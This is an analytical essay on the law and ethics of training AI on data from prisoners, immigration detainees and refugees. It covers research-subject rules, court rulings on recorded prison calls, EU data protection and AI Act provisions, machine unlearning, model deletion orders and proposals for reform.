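The trouble is the exclusion for security work, which covers authorised operations in support of homeland security "as determined by each agency". ICE's own department therefore decides whether ICE's project counts. Using voice profiles to monitor detainees would almost certainly qualify as operations. It is less clear whether the exclusion would cover a contractor first spending six months using archived calls to find out how often the software confuses two speakers, because that is testing and evaluation in the ordinary sense.

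Even if collecting a detainee's data counts as research, the rules on prisoner research apply only if the detainee counts as a prisoner. Many immigration detainees are held in county jails, which are penal institutions, so the definition seems to cover them. Others are held in immigrant-only centres. The definition includes people in "other facilities" if the law sends them there as an alternative to prosecution or prison, but immigration detention is usually not an alternative to either. Two members of the same family, facing the same deportation case, could therefore have different research protections depending on which building had a free bed when ICE placed them.

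The definition also excludes people under electronic monitoring in the community, as the Institute of Medicine pointed out. Training slides from JCOIN (2024), a research network on opioid addiction in the justice system, say that a short stay in custody may not trigger Subpart C. The slides describe the trigger as contact between researchers and a prisoner, which leaves some doubt about whether Subpart C covers studies that use only recordings.

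Exemptions are less of a problem, because the revised rule allows them for research involving prisoners only in studies of a broader population that "only incidentally includes prisoners", as the health system Geisinger summarises it. The Federal Register's *Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2024) updated the text of Subpart C to match this in October 2024 and described the change as not substantive. A study of 100,000 phone customers could qualify even if 40 of them were in jail, but a study of a detention centre's phone archive could not, because everyone who made the calls was in custody.

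### American courts and prison calls

Courts have mostly rejected prisoners' arguments that their recorded calls were private. In 1996 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Van Poyck* that no prisoner should reasonably expect privacy in an ordinary outgoing call. The federal wiretapping law permits recording if one person on the line consents, and courts generally treat prisoners as consenting if they keep talking after hearing a notice that the call is recorded. Legal privilege does protect properly arranged calls to lawyers.

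*People v. Diaz*, which New York's highest court decided in 2019, is the closest case on secondary use. A man awaiting trial knew that the jail recorded his calls, but nobody had told him that prosecutors could get the recordings. The court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy once he knew he was being recorded, so the jail could give the recordings to prosecutors. If a warning about one use is enough to permit another, a prisoner will find it hard to argue that the constitution stops a jail from sharing his calls with a developer.

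But these cases concerned evidence of crimes. The courts did not decide whether a phone company may keep private conversations and make a product from them, and the reasons for letting a prosecutor hear a threat don't obviously apply to the company's use.

Securus once tried to take the argument much further. Someone gained unauthorised access to recordings of calls between Aaron Hernandez, a former professional football player awaiting trial in Massachusetts, and his fiancée. Hernandez sued Securus for failing to protect the recordings. Prison Policy Initiative's *Phone Tag to Computer Hack* (2017) quotes the company's reply that "inmates have no expectation of privacy in their communications". Securus argued that he had therefore suffered no injury a court could recognise. A federal court sent the case back to the state courts because it involved no federal law, and did not rule on that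 argument.

Securus argues as if a person who lacks privacy from one party lacks it from everyone. Hernandez had accepted that jail officials could listen, but it doesn't follow that he had accepted a stranger listening.

State laws on biometric data could help protect voiceprints, but they also have gaps. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before taking a voiceprint, which is among the strongest protections in American law. But the law exempts contractors working for state or local government, as prison phone companies do.

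### Labellers as workers or subjects

A prisoner who labels building permits works directly with the developer's software, but that contact does not determine whether he is a research subject. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) examines the same question for crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for AI researchers. Some institutions treat all crowdworkers as human subjects, and others think they hardly ever are. Few of the papers that use crowdworkers mention any ethics review.

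They argue that whether the Common Rule applies depends on "aboutness", meaning whom or what the data are about and whom or what the analysis is about. If a labeller marks a permit as approved, his answer is about a building, and he is a worker. If the researcher records how long he took, or asks whether a violent text upset him, and then studies that data, the research is about him.

A prisoner's answer can be used both to label data and to study prisoners. Vainu compared several prisoners' answers to the same question to check the label for an article. If it had used the disagreements to compare prisoners with free workers, it would have been studying the prisoners, though hardly as individuals, since the work was anonymous.

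Kaushik and colleagues also identify a loophole. One team can collect information from workers without analysing the workers, then release it without names. Another team can download the data and study the workers without contacting them or knowing who they are. Each team has reason to think it isn't doing human subjects research, although a single team that did both jobs would be. Prison records pass between organisations in a similar way.

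Treating labellers as workers rather than research subjects seems right for most labelling. A review board that had to approve every task that involves sorting articles would have less time for risky studies. But classifying someone as a worker helps only if employment law protects them. American courts generally hold that the federal minimum wage does not cover prisoners who work for the prison, so a prison labeller could lack both that protection and the protections for research subjects.

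Some international labour law applies. The Forced Labour Convention of 1930 binds the countries that have ratified it, which include Finland but not the United States, and restricts placing prisoners at the disposal of private companies. The International Labour Organization's experts accept prison work for private companies if the prisoner freely agrees and the conditions are close to those of a free worker. On that view, the important facts about the Finnish programme are the pay and the chance to choose another job.

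### European data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any handling of personal data, including training a model, whether or not the work counts as research. It binds companies and most public bodies. A developer needs a legal basis for using the data, and consent is only one of several.

Consent counts only if a person can refuse without suffering for it. The regulation's introductory text adds that consent is unlikely to be valid where there is a "clear imbalance" of power, especially if a public authority is asking. That text helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself. Its description closely fits an asylum applicant whose consent is sought by the office that will decide her claim.

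An asylum office that can't rely on an applicant's consent may still be able to use her data under a statute that gives it the task, as Germany's asylum office does for its dialect test. American officials who doubted that prisoners could consent freely to drug trials banned most of the trials. European law often responds to the same doubt by no longer asking for consent and relying on limits set by a legislature. Those limits may be good, but the applicant can no longer veto the use of her data.

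Police and prisons mostly come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which each country must write into its own law. The directive covers criminal investigations and the carrying out of sentences, so it applies to a convicted prisoner's phone calls. Authorities may use voiceprints and other biometric data for identification only where strictly necessary, and they need a legal basis to reuse prison data for purposes other than law enforcement. A phone company that wanted to train a commercial product on prison recordings would normally have to comply with the GDPR, and the prison's security needs would not be enough to justify that use.

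In *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against letting police keep a convicted drink-driver's photograph, fingerprints and DNA profile indefinitely. The court's judgments bind the countries they concern. Police who must eventually delete photographs will find it harder to supply a mugshot collection covering fifteen years, but the ruling doesn't prevent them from sharing the photographs before then.

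These laws largely don't reach UN agencies because the agencies have legal immunity. UNHCR follows its own data protection policy. A Rohingya refugee who thinks UNHCR broke that policy can complain to the agency but can't easily take it to court.

### Testing AI on people in Europe

The EU's AI Act has a consent rule written for tests of AI, which American law lacks. It applies when a developer tests a high-risk system in real conditions before putting it on the market. High-risk systems include many that police, prisons and asylum offices use to assess people. The developer needs approval from a public authority and informed consent from the people it tests the system on. They can withdraw at any time without suffering for it and ask for their data to be deleted.

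In law enforcement, which under this act includes carrying out criminal sentences, a developer can skip consent if asking for it would prevent the test. The test and its results must then have no negative effect on the people concerned, and the developer must delete their personal data afterwards.

Suppose a European prison wanted to test a tool like Michigan's, which predicts violence. It could argue that the most violent men would refuse, which would ruin the test. Under the exception, it could then compare the tool's predictions with what happened over the next few months, which is a sensible way to find out whether the tool works, but it couldn't move anyone to a stricter wing because of a prediction. Prisoners could dispute whether refusals would really "prevent" the test or just make it less convenient, but only if they knew about the test.

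An asylum office doesn't normally count as law enforcement, so it would need applicants' consent for a test like this. But it could avoid the testing rules by putting the software into ordinary service, which would require human oversight and accuracy checks, among other duties, but not consent. Germany introduced its dialect software this way, before the act existed. Whether a project counts as research or operations therefore matters in Europe too, though an office using the software operationally has more rules to follow than the Bureau of Prisons had with START.

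The consent rule also doesn't cover training on stored recordings, because nobody is testing a system on people in real conditions. Data protection law has to cover that training instead.

The testing rules began to apply on August 2, 2026. Most duties for high-risk systems, including checks on where training data came from and why it was originally collected, were due to start that day. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to postpone these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as policing and asylum. Systems that public authorities already use generally have until August 2030 to comply. So the people most likely to face an older system, such as applicants who take the dialect test, may wait longest for protection.

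### Guidance for prisons and the ban on experiments

In October 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, adopted a recommendation on AI in prisons and probation, the European text that deals most directly with prisoners. Under the recommendation, the use of AI should be necessary and proportionate, a human should review decisions that affect people's rights, and technology should not replace contact between staff and prisoners. It also covers the companies that design these systems.

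The recommendation is only guidance, so a prisoner can't sue a prison for ignoring it, although a court may consult it when deciding whether the prison breached a binding right such as privacy. Its practical value is probably in contracts. A prison service that wants to follow the recommendation can require a phone company to explain what it does with recordings, and can refuse to buy from one that won't.

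The oldest relevant rule, Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, is also among the strongest on paper. The 1966 treaty forbids subjecting anyone "without his free consent to medical or scientific experimentation". The same article bans torture, and governments can't suspend either ban, even in an emergency. The UN committee that monitors the treaty has said that prisoners need special protection because their ability to consent is in doubt, and that nobody should subject them to experiments that might damage their health. The committee's comments are influential but don't bind governments as the treaty does.

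It is unclear how much AI work counts as "scientific experimentation". Training a model on old phone calls does nothing new to the callers, and a court would have to read that phrase very broadly to include this. Testing an unproven emotion-recognition camera on a detainee is much closer to the ordinary meaning.

The treaty is also hard to enforce. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that people could not rely on its main articles directly in American courts. Israel has ratified it but denies that it applies in the occupied territories, a position the International Court of Justice rejected in 2004. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it.

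## Applying the prison safeguards to AI data

The US government banned most nontherapeutic research on prisoners and never adopted the conditions under which the National Commission would have allowed some of it. Those conditions are still useful, because a prison, company or aid agency can apply them to a proposed dataset whether or not the law calls the project research. Adapted from drug trials to data, they become six tests:

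1. The collector has a compelling reason to use these people in particular. Convenience doesn't count.
2. Free people take part on the same terms. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research suggested that if reviewers suspected a project had gone to prisoners because of its risks, they could require the researchers to include free people as well.
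3. People can refuse without losing phone calls, a chance of parole, aid or legal status.
4. The collector pays what it would have to pay free people.
5. Outsiders can inspect the project, and people can complain about it safely. The commission wanted an accrediting office that could enter the prison freely and interview any willing prisoner in private.
6. The collector proves all this before starting. Nobody else has to prove that the project is harmful.

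### Four datasets

The table applies the tests to four cases. The iris scans in it are those UNHCR took from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. There is no evidence that anyone trained AI on them, so the verdicts on them are based on their use as a register for giving out aid.

| Test | Texas call model | Finnish labelling | NIST's main mugshot test set | Iris registration in Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
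| Compelling reason | Partly | No | Yes, for very large searches | Yes, for giving out aid |
| Free people on the same terms | No | Partly | Partly | Doesn't apply |
| Refusal without serious loss | No | Mostly | No | No |
| Fair pay | No | No | No pay, but a tiny burden | Doesn't apply |
| Access and complaints | None known | Mostly | No | Weak |
| Proof from the collector | No | Partly | Mostly | Partly |

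Securus has a reason to use some prisoners' speech. A model that has to understand calls from Texas prisons must learn how people there talk, and actors would probably be bad at inventing the coded language. But that doesn't obviously justify using seven years of calls without asking. Securus could have invited volunteers, or begun with recordings that prosecutors had already played in court. Volunteers might avoid talking about crimes, and the court recordings would include few innocent calls, so the model might well be worse. But it is up to Securus to show how much worse, and it has published no comparison.

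The Finnish programme fails two tests but is still the least troubling of the four. Vainu and Metroc needed people who could read Finnish, nearly all of whom are outside prison. But the commission exempted low-risk studies of prison life and research likely to help the prisoner from its demand for compelling reasons. Sorting building permits is very safe, and most of the prisoners who do it can switch to another job. The low pay is a reason to raise wages rather than close the programme. University researchers have watched the work, and prisoners can complain to Finland's parliamentary ombudsman, who inspects prisons.

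NIST's mugshot collection is harder to judge because the people in it couldn't refuse, but a test that large couldn't rely on volunteers. NIST also tests software on photographs of travellers, who weren't asked either, so the burden doesn't fall only on arrested people. It publishes its methods and results but doesn't share the mugshots. On balance, the large test seems acceptable. The smaller study of portraits for identity cards doesn't seem acceptable, because it could have used volunteers.

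An aid register has to contain the people who claim aid, so it makes no sense to require that free people be enrolled on the same terms. But a Rohingya family who refused to register could not get the card they needed for food. UNHCR could fix this by offering another way to prove identity to anyone who didn't want an iris scan. If it gave the scans to a company to train recognition software, the project would fail nearly every test. The company wouldn't need refugees' scans, since it could pay free people for theirs.

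The refusal test probably deserves the most weight, because someone who can safely say no can turn down bad pay or a badly run project. If he can't refuse safely, his protection depends entirely on the other tests, so the collector should have to meet a much higher standard on them.

### Removing a person from a model

A model keeps what it has learned from a prisoner's calls even after the company deletes them, whereas a drug usually clears the body within days of a volunteer leaving a trial.

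The surest remedy is to delete the prisoner's calls and retrain the model from the start. This repeats the whole cost of training, so a developer would want to save up deletion requests and handle them together.

Machine unlearning is an attempt to adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if the developer had trained it without the man's calls. It is meant to take less computation than retraining. Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the calls would. It is approximate if the two sets of probabilities differ by no more than a stated amount. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) write in *Position* that exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models.

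They also complain that researchers use "unlearning" for methods that only change what a model will say. Suppose Securus stopped its model from repeating anything from one man's calls. This would better protect his privacy, but the model could still use the slang it had learned from him to flag his friends. It would do little for a prisoner who wants to withdraw mainly because he objects to helping build the system.

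Even hiding the information is difficult. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, taught a small language model facts about invented authors and then used four methods to make it forget two of them. Several of the methods did well on a standard test of forgetting. But when the researchers used a second model to probe for the same facts less directly, such as through role play, between 72.8 and 84.3 percent of the answers leaked information. That was only a small improvement on the 87.5 percent that leaked without any attempt at forgetting. These figures count partial leaks, and a small model trained on invented authors may behave differently from a commercial one.

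Information removed from a model can also come back later. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which further training on harmless related material restored facts that a model had supposedly lost. A prison phone company that updates its model every few months could accidentally restore removed information in the same way.

Unlearning has a more basic problem when developers train a model in stages, as they usually do when they adapt a general language model to a special job. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) covers common methods that adjust a model using only the data it is supposed to forget. The researchers trained models on the same material in different orders and then applied the same unlearning method. The damage to the models' accuracy on a set of maths problems varied by more than 20 percent, depending on the order.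 A method that ignores the order therefore can't match retraining in every case, though retraining itself avoids the problem.

The company has to find a prisoner's records before it can remove them. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes software that keeps each record linked to its author while developers clean, cut up and combine the data. Without such links, a developer may know only which batch contains the person's records, and the paper reports that deleting whole batches removes 10 to 100 times as much data as necessary. To remove one man's 400 calls, the company might have to delete between 4,000 and 40,000. Prison calls are easier to trace than most data because each one belongs to a numbered account, although calls a man made with someone else's PIN would be harder to find. Tracing calls also requires the company to keep a record of who made each one, which makes a leak more dangerous.

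If a model had learned from 100,000 prisoners, retraining it without one of them would also barely change which calls it flags. Prisoners would have much more influence if they could refuse before training, because a company that lost a third of its callers might have to offer them something.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can avoid the problem of unlearning by making a company destroy the whole model. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), first did this in 2019, when it ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms built on illegally collected Facebook data. In 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum, a photo storage company, ninety days to destroy any models developed with illegally collected user data. JOLT Digest reports that Commissioner Rohit Chopra contrasted this order with earlier cases in which Google paid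 $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both kept their algorithms.

A recent Korean case is closer to the prison calls because it was about secondary use of data. In 2018 the payment company Kakao Pay sent Alipay information about roughly 16 million users, including their balances and recent payments. Alipay used it to build a model that predicted whether a customer of Apple's App Store would have enough money to pay. South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC (2025), ordered Alipay to destroy the model. It also fined Kakao Pay about $4.16 million, or roughly 10 cents for each of the 40 million people whose data it had eventually sent. Kakao Pay challenged its punishment in court and lost. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that the judges held that users' consent to identity checks and billing didn't cover building the model. New York's highest court took nearly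 the opposite view of jail calls, ruling that a warning about recording was enough to let prosecutors have them.

European regulators have similar powers. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024) summarises an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. These regulators can order a company to erase some of the data, all of it or the model itself, depending on what is proportionate and whether the company could retrain. Slides from the EDPB (2025) add that, unless the developer has properly anonymised the model, unlawful training can affect whether anyone may lawfully use it afterwards. It is therefore in a European prison service's own interest to ask a supplier where its training data came from.

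The FTC may be losing interest in this remedy. In March 2026 it settled a case against the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photographs to the face recognition company Clarifai in 2014 without telling them. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* notes that the settlement didn't require anyone to delete data. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the photographs, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. Nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from them are still in use.

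Deletion orders help captive people in one way, because a regulator can issue them without waiting for a prisoner to discover what happened and complain. But they come late. Clarifai had the photographs for 12 years, and the Korean order came more than six years after Kakao Pay first sent the data. A prison model could flag many calls in that time, and deleting the model would not undo a prisoner's transfer to a stricter wing over a flagged call.

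### Where the medical comparison breaks down

A drug trial usually needs the consent of one person, but a phone call has two speakers. Even a prisoner who freely agreed to have his calls used for training could not agree for the sister he called. Securus could ask her separately or remove her half of the conversation. Removing her half would often leave the model with answers to unknown questions, which would be less useful but better than using her words without her consent.

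Free people are starting to get stronger protection on this point. On December 4, 2026, the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train AI on private messages from accounts that users had connected to their AI agents. The regulator considered such training a serious intrusion on users and the people who wrote to them, and a breach of EU data protection law. In the United States, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a continuing stream of lawsuits over voice agents and meeting notetakers that capture conversations. Irish law doesn't bind a Texas prison, and prison callers have heard a recording notice. But if companies can't train on a free person's emails in Dublin, a company that trains on a prisoner's calls to his mother is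 not treating him on the same terms as free people.

Another difference is that a dataset can be copied endlessly without loss, while a blood sample usually runs out, though researchers have kept some human cells growing for decades. After the FBI mailed out its CD-ROMs of prisoners' tattoos, neither NIST nor the FBI could get every copy back. A collector should therefore keep the data in one place and let developers send their software to it, as NIST does with its main mugshot collection.

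The finished product can also be used against the people who supplied the data. None of the six tests adequately addresses this, because the commission was thinking about medicines, which might at least help someone. If Huawei had trained its "Uyghur alarm" on data from well-paid Uyghur volunteers living freely abroad, the project could have passed several of the tests, but the alarm would be just as bad. Applying the tests to AI requires an additional test of what the finished system will do and to whom.

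American review boards are badly placed to ask that question because, under the Common Rule, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the research. That makes some sense for medicine, where a board could otherwise block a study because it disliked a policy that might follow. But it excludes most of the danger of a call-monitoring model, which comes from how the model is later used.

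The medical comparison can also make data collection look worse than it is. Recording a voice doesn't cause scars or a fever. A prisoner labeling newspaper articles doesn't need a doctor on call, and it would be absurd to require 17 standards for living conditions before he could start. For most data, the collector should have to show that the information is secure and that its use won't hurt people. But when a mistake could lead to someone's arrest or deportation, something close to the full set of drug-trial safeguards seems right.

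### Objections to stricter rules

If developers leave captive people out of their data, their software may work worse on them. Error rates differ between racial groups for voices as well as for the faces in NIST's 2019 study. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' speech recognition systems in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. On average the systems got about 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. One of the five was Amazon, whose service now transcribes prison calls for LeoTech. Speech recognition has improved a lot since then, and the current gap on prison calls is unknown, but a badly transcribed joke could still get someone investigated.

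This is a good reason to collect speech from more kinds of people, but a weaker reason to collect it from prisoners. Koenecke's team measured the gap using recorded interviews with people outside prison. Some prison slang and the poor sound of jail phones may be impossible to study that way, so a developer might need a small set of real calls for testing, preferably from volunteers. Better accuracy helps a prisoner only if the system would be used on him anyway or does something he wants, such as translating a medical form.

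Bans can also cost prisoners money. The participants at Jackson wanted to keep their drug trials, and most Finnish prisoners who tried labelling wanted to continue. This is a strong reason not to ban paid labelling, but it doesn't apply to the Texas calls. Securus pays the callers nothing, so they would lose no income if it stopped training on their conversations.

Demand could also move to other poor people, as it did when drug companies turned to unemployed volunteers. This could easily happen with labelling, and a refugee in Kenya might end up doing the same task for less money. The move would probably be an improvement for recorded speech, because a company that couldn't use prisoners' calls might hire former prisoners to record conversations. They might be poor and badly paid, but they would be free to go home and would know what they were selling.

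Prison officials have a different objection, which is that security doesn't depend on consent. A prison doesn't ask permission to search a cell, and it would be foolish to let a man who was planning a stabbing opt out of having his calls monitored. That seems right about monitoring. But "monitoring" covers several things that need separate reasons:

- Listening to a call, or searching it with software, can stop an attack.
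- Keeping the recording for a limited time can help an investigation.
- Keeping millions of innocent calls for years to train a model might improve future monitoring.
- Using that model to win contracts in other states mainly benefits the company.

A prison can justify listening to calls without consent and still have no good reason for the last of these. Training is harder to judge because a better model might flag fewer innocent calls, which would benefit prisoners too, and a flat ban could leave them with less accurate surveillance. A reasonable compromise would be to train only on calls from people who agree, unless the state can show publicly that this doesn't work. If it can, the state should own the model, use it only in its own prisons, and forbid the company to keep the recordings or reuse what it built. Securus might then charge more for the work, but the increase would at least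 show how much the data is worth to the company.

### Proposals for reform

Few of the existing proposals deal with captive people's data as a single problem. Most would repair one part of it.

Human Rights Watch has the most practical proposal on refusal, which is to keep data collection for repatriation separate from registration for aid. The same separation would work for prison phones. A prisoner could open his phone account first, and someone who can't cut off his calls could ask him about AI training weeks later.

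Worth Rises, Bianca Tylek's organisation, campaigns for free calls. Free calls would help families a great deal, but they wouldn't let anyone refuse to have their calls used for training. UCC Media Justice is fighting the higher price caps in court. If it won, companies might find it harder to pass the cost of surveillance on to callers, but they could still train on the recordings.

Lehtiniemi wants labelling to be closely monitored rather than banned. He argues that people who assume AI can only do harm also assume that rules have no effect, and so miss the chance to learn from unusual cases like the Finnish prisons. His argument is persuasive as long as someone keeps monitoring the work. For refugee labellers, al-Hammada wants investment and better support for remote work.

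Technical researchers have proposed two more modest changes, neither of which gives prisoners a right to have anything removed. Yoon and colleagues want developers who claim that a model has forgotten something to say exactly what they guarantee, and to compare that model with a retrained one. This would stop a phone company from describing a filter as deletion. *OriginBlame* would make it easier to find a person's records, and its software recovered 96 to 98 percent of the links after developers had altered the data.

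American officials disagree about what should happen after a violation. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts called Clarifai's deletion a step in the right direction and said the FTC should never have settled for less. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said all options were open but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". By Meador's standard, deletion would often be the right remedy for a model built on prisoners' calls, since a promise to be more honest in future would leave the model in use.

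The Institute of Medicine's committee wanted a public national registry of research on prisoners in 2006, and extending the idea to datasets would be fairly cheap. Each entry could name the people the data came from, the company that holds the data, and any models trained on it. A family in Texas could then look up what happened to their calls instead of learning it from a magazine.
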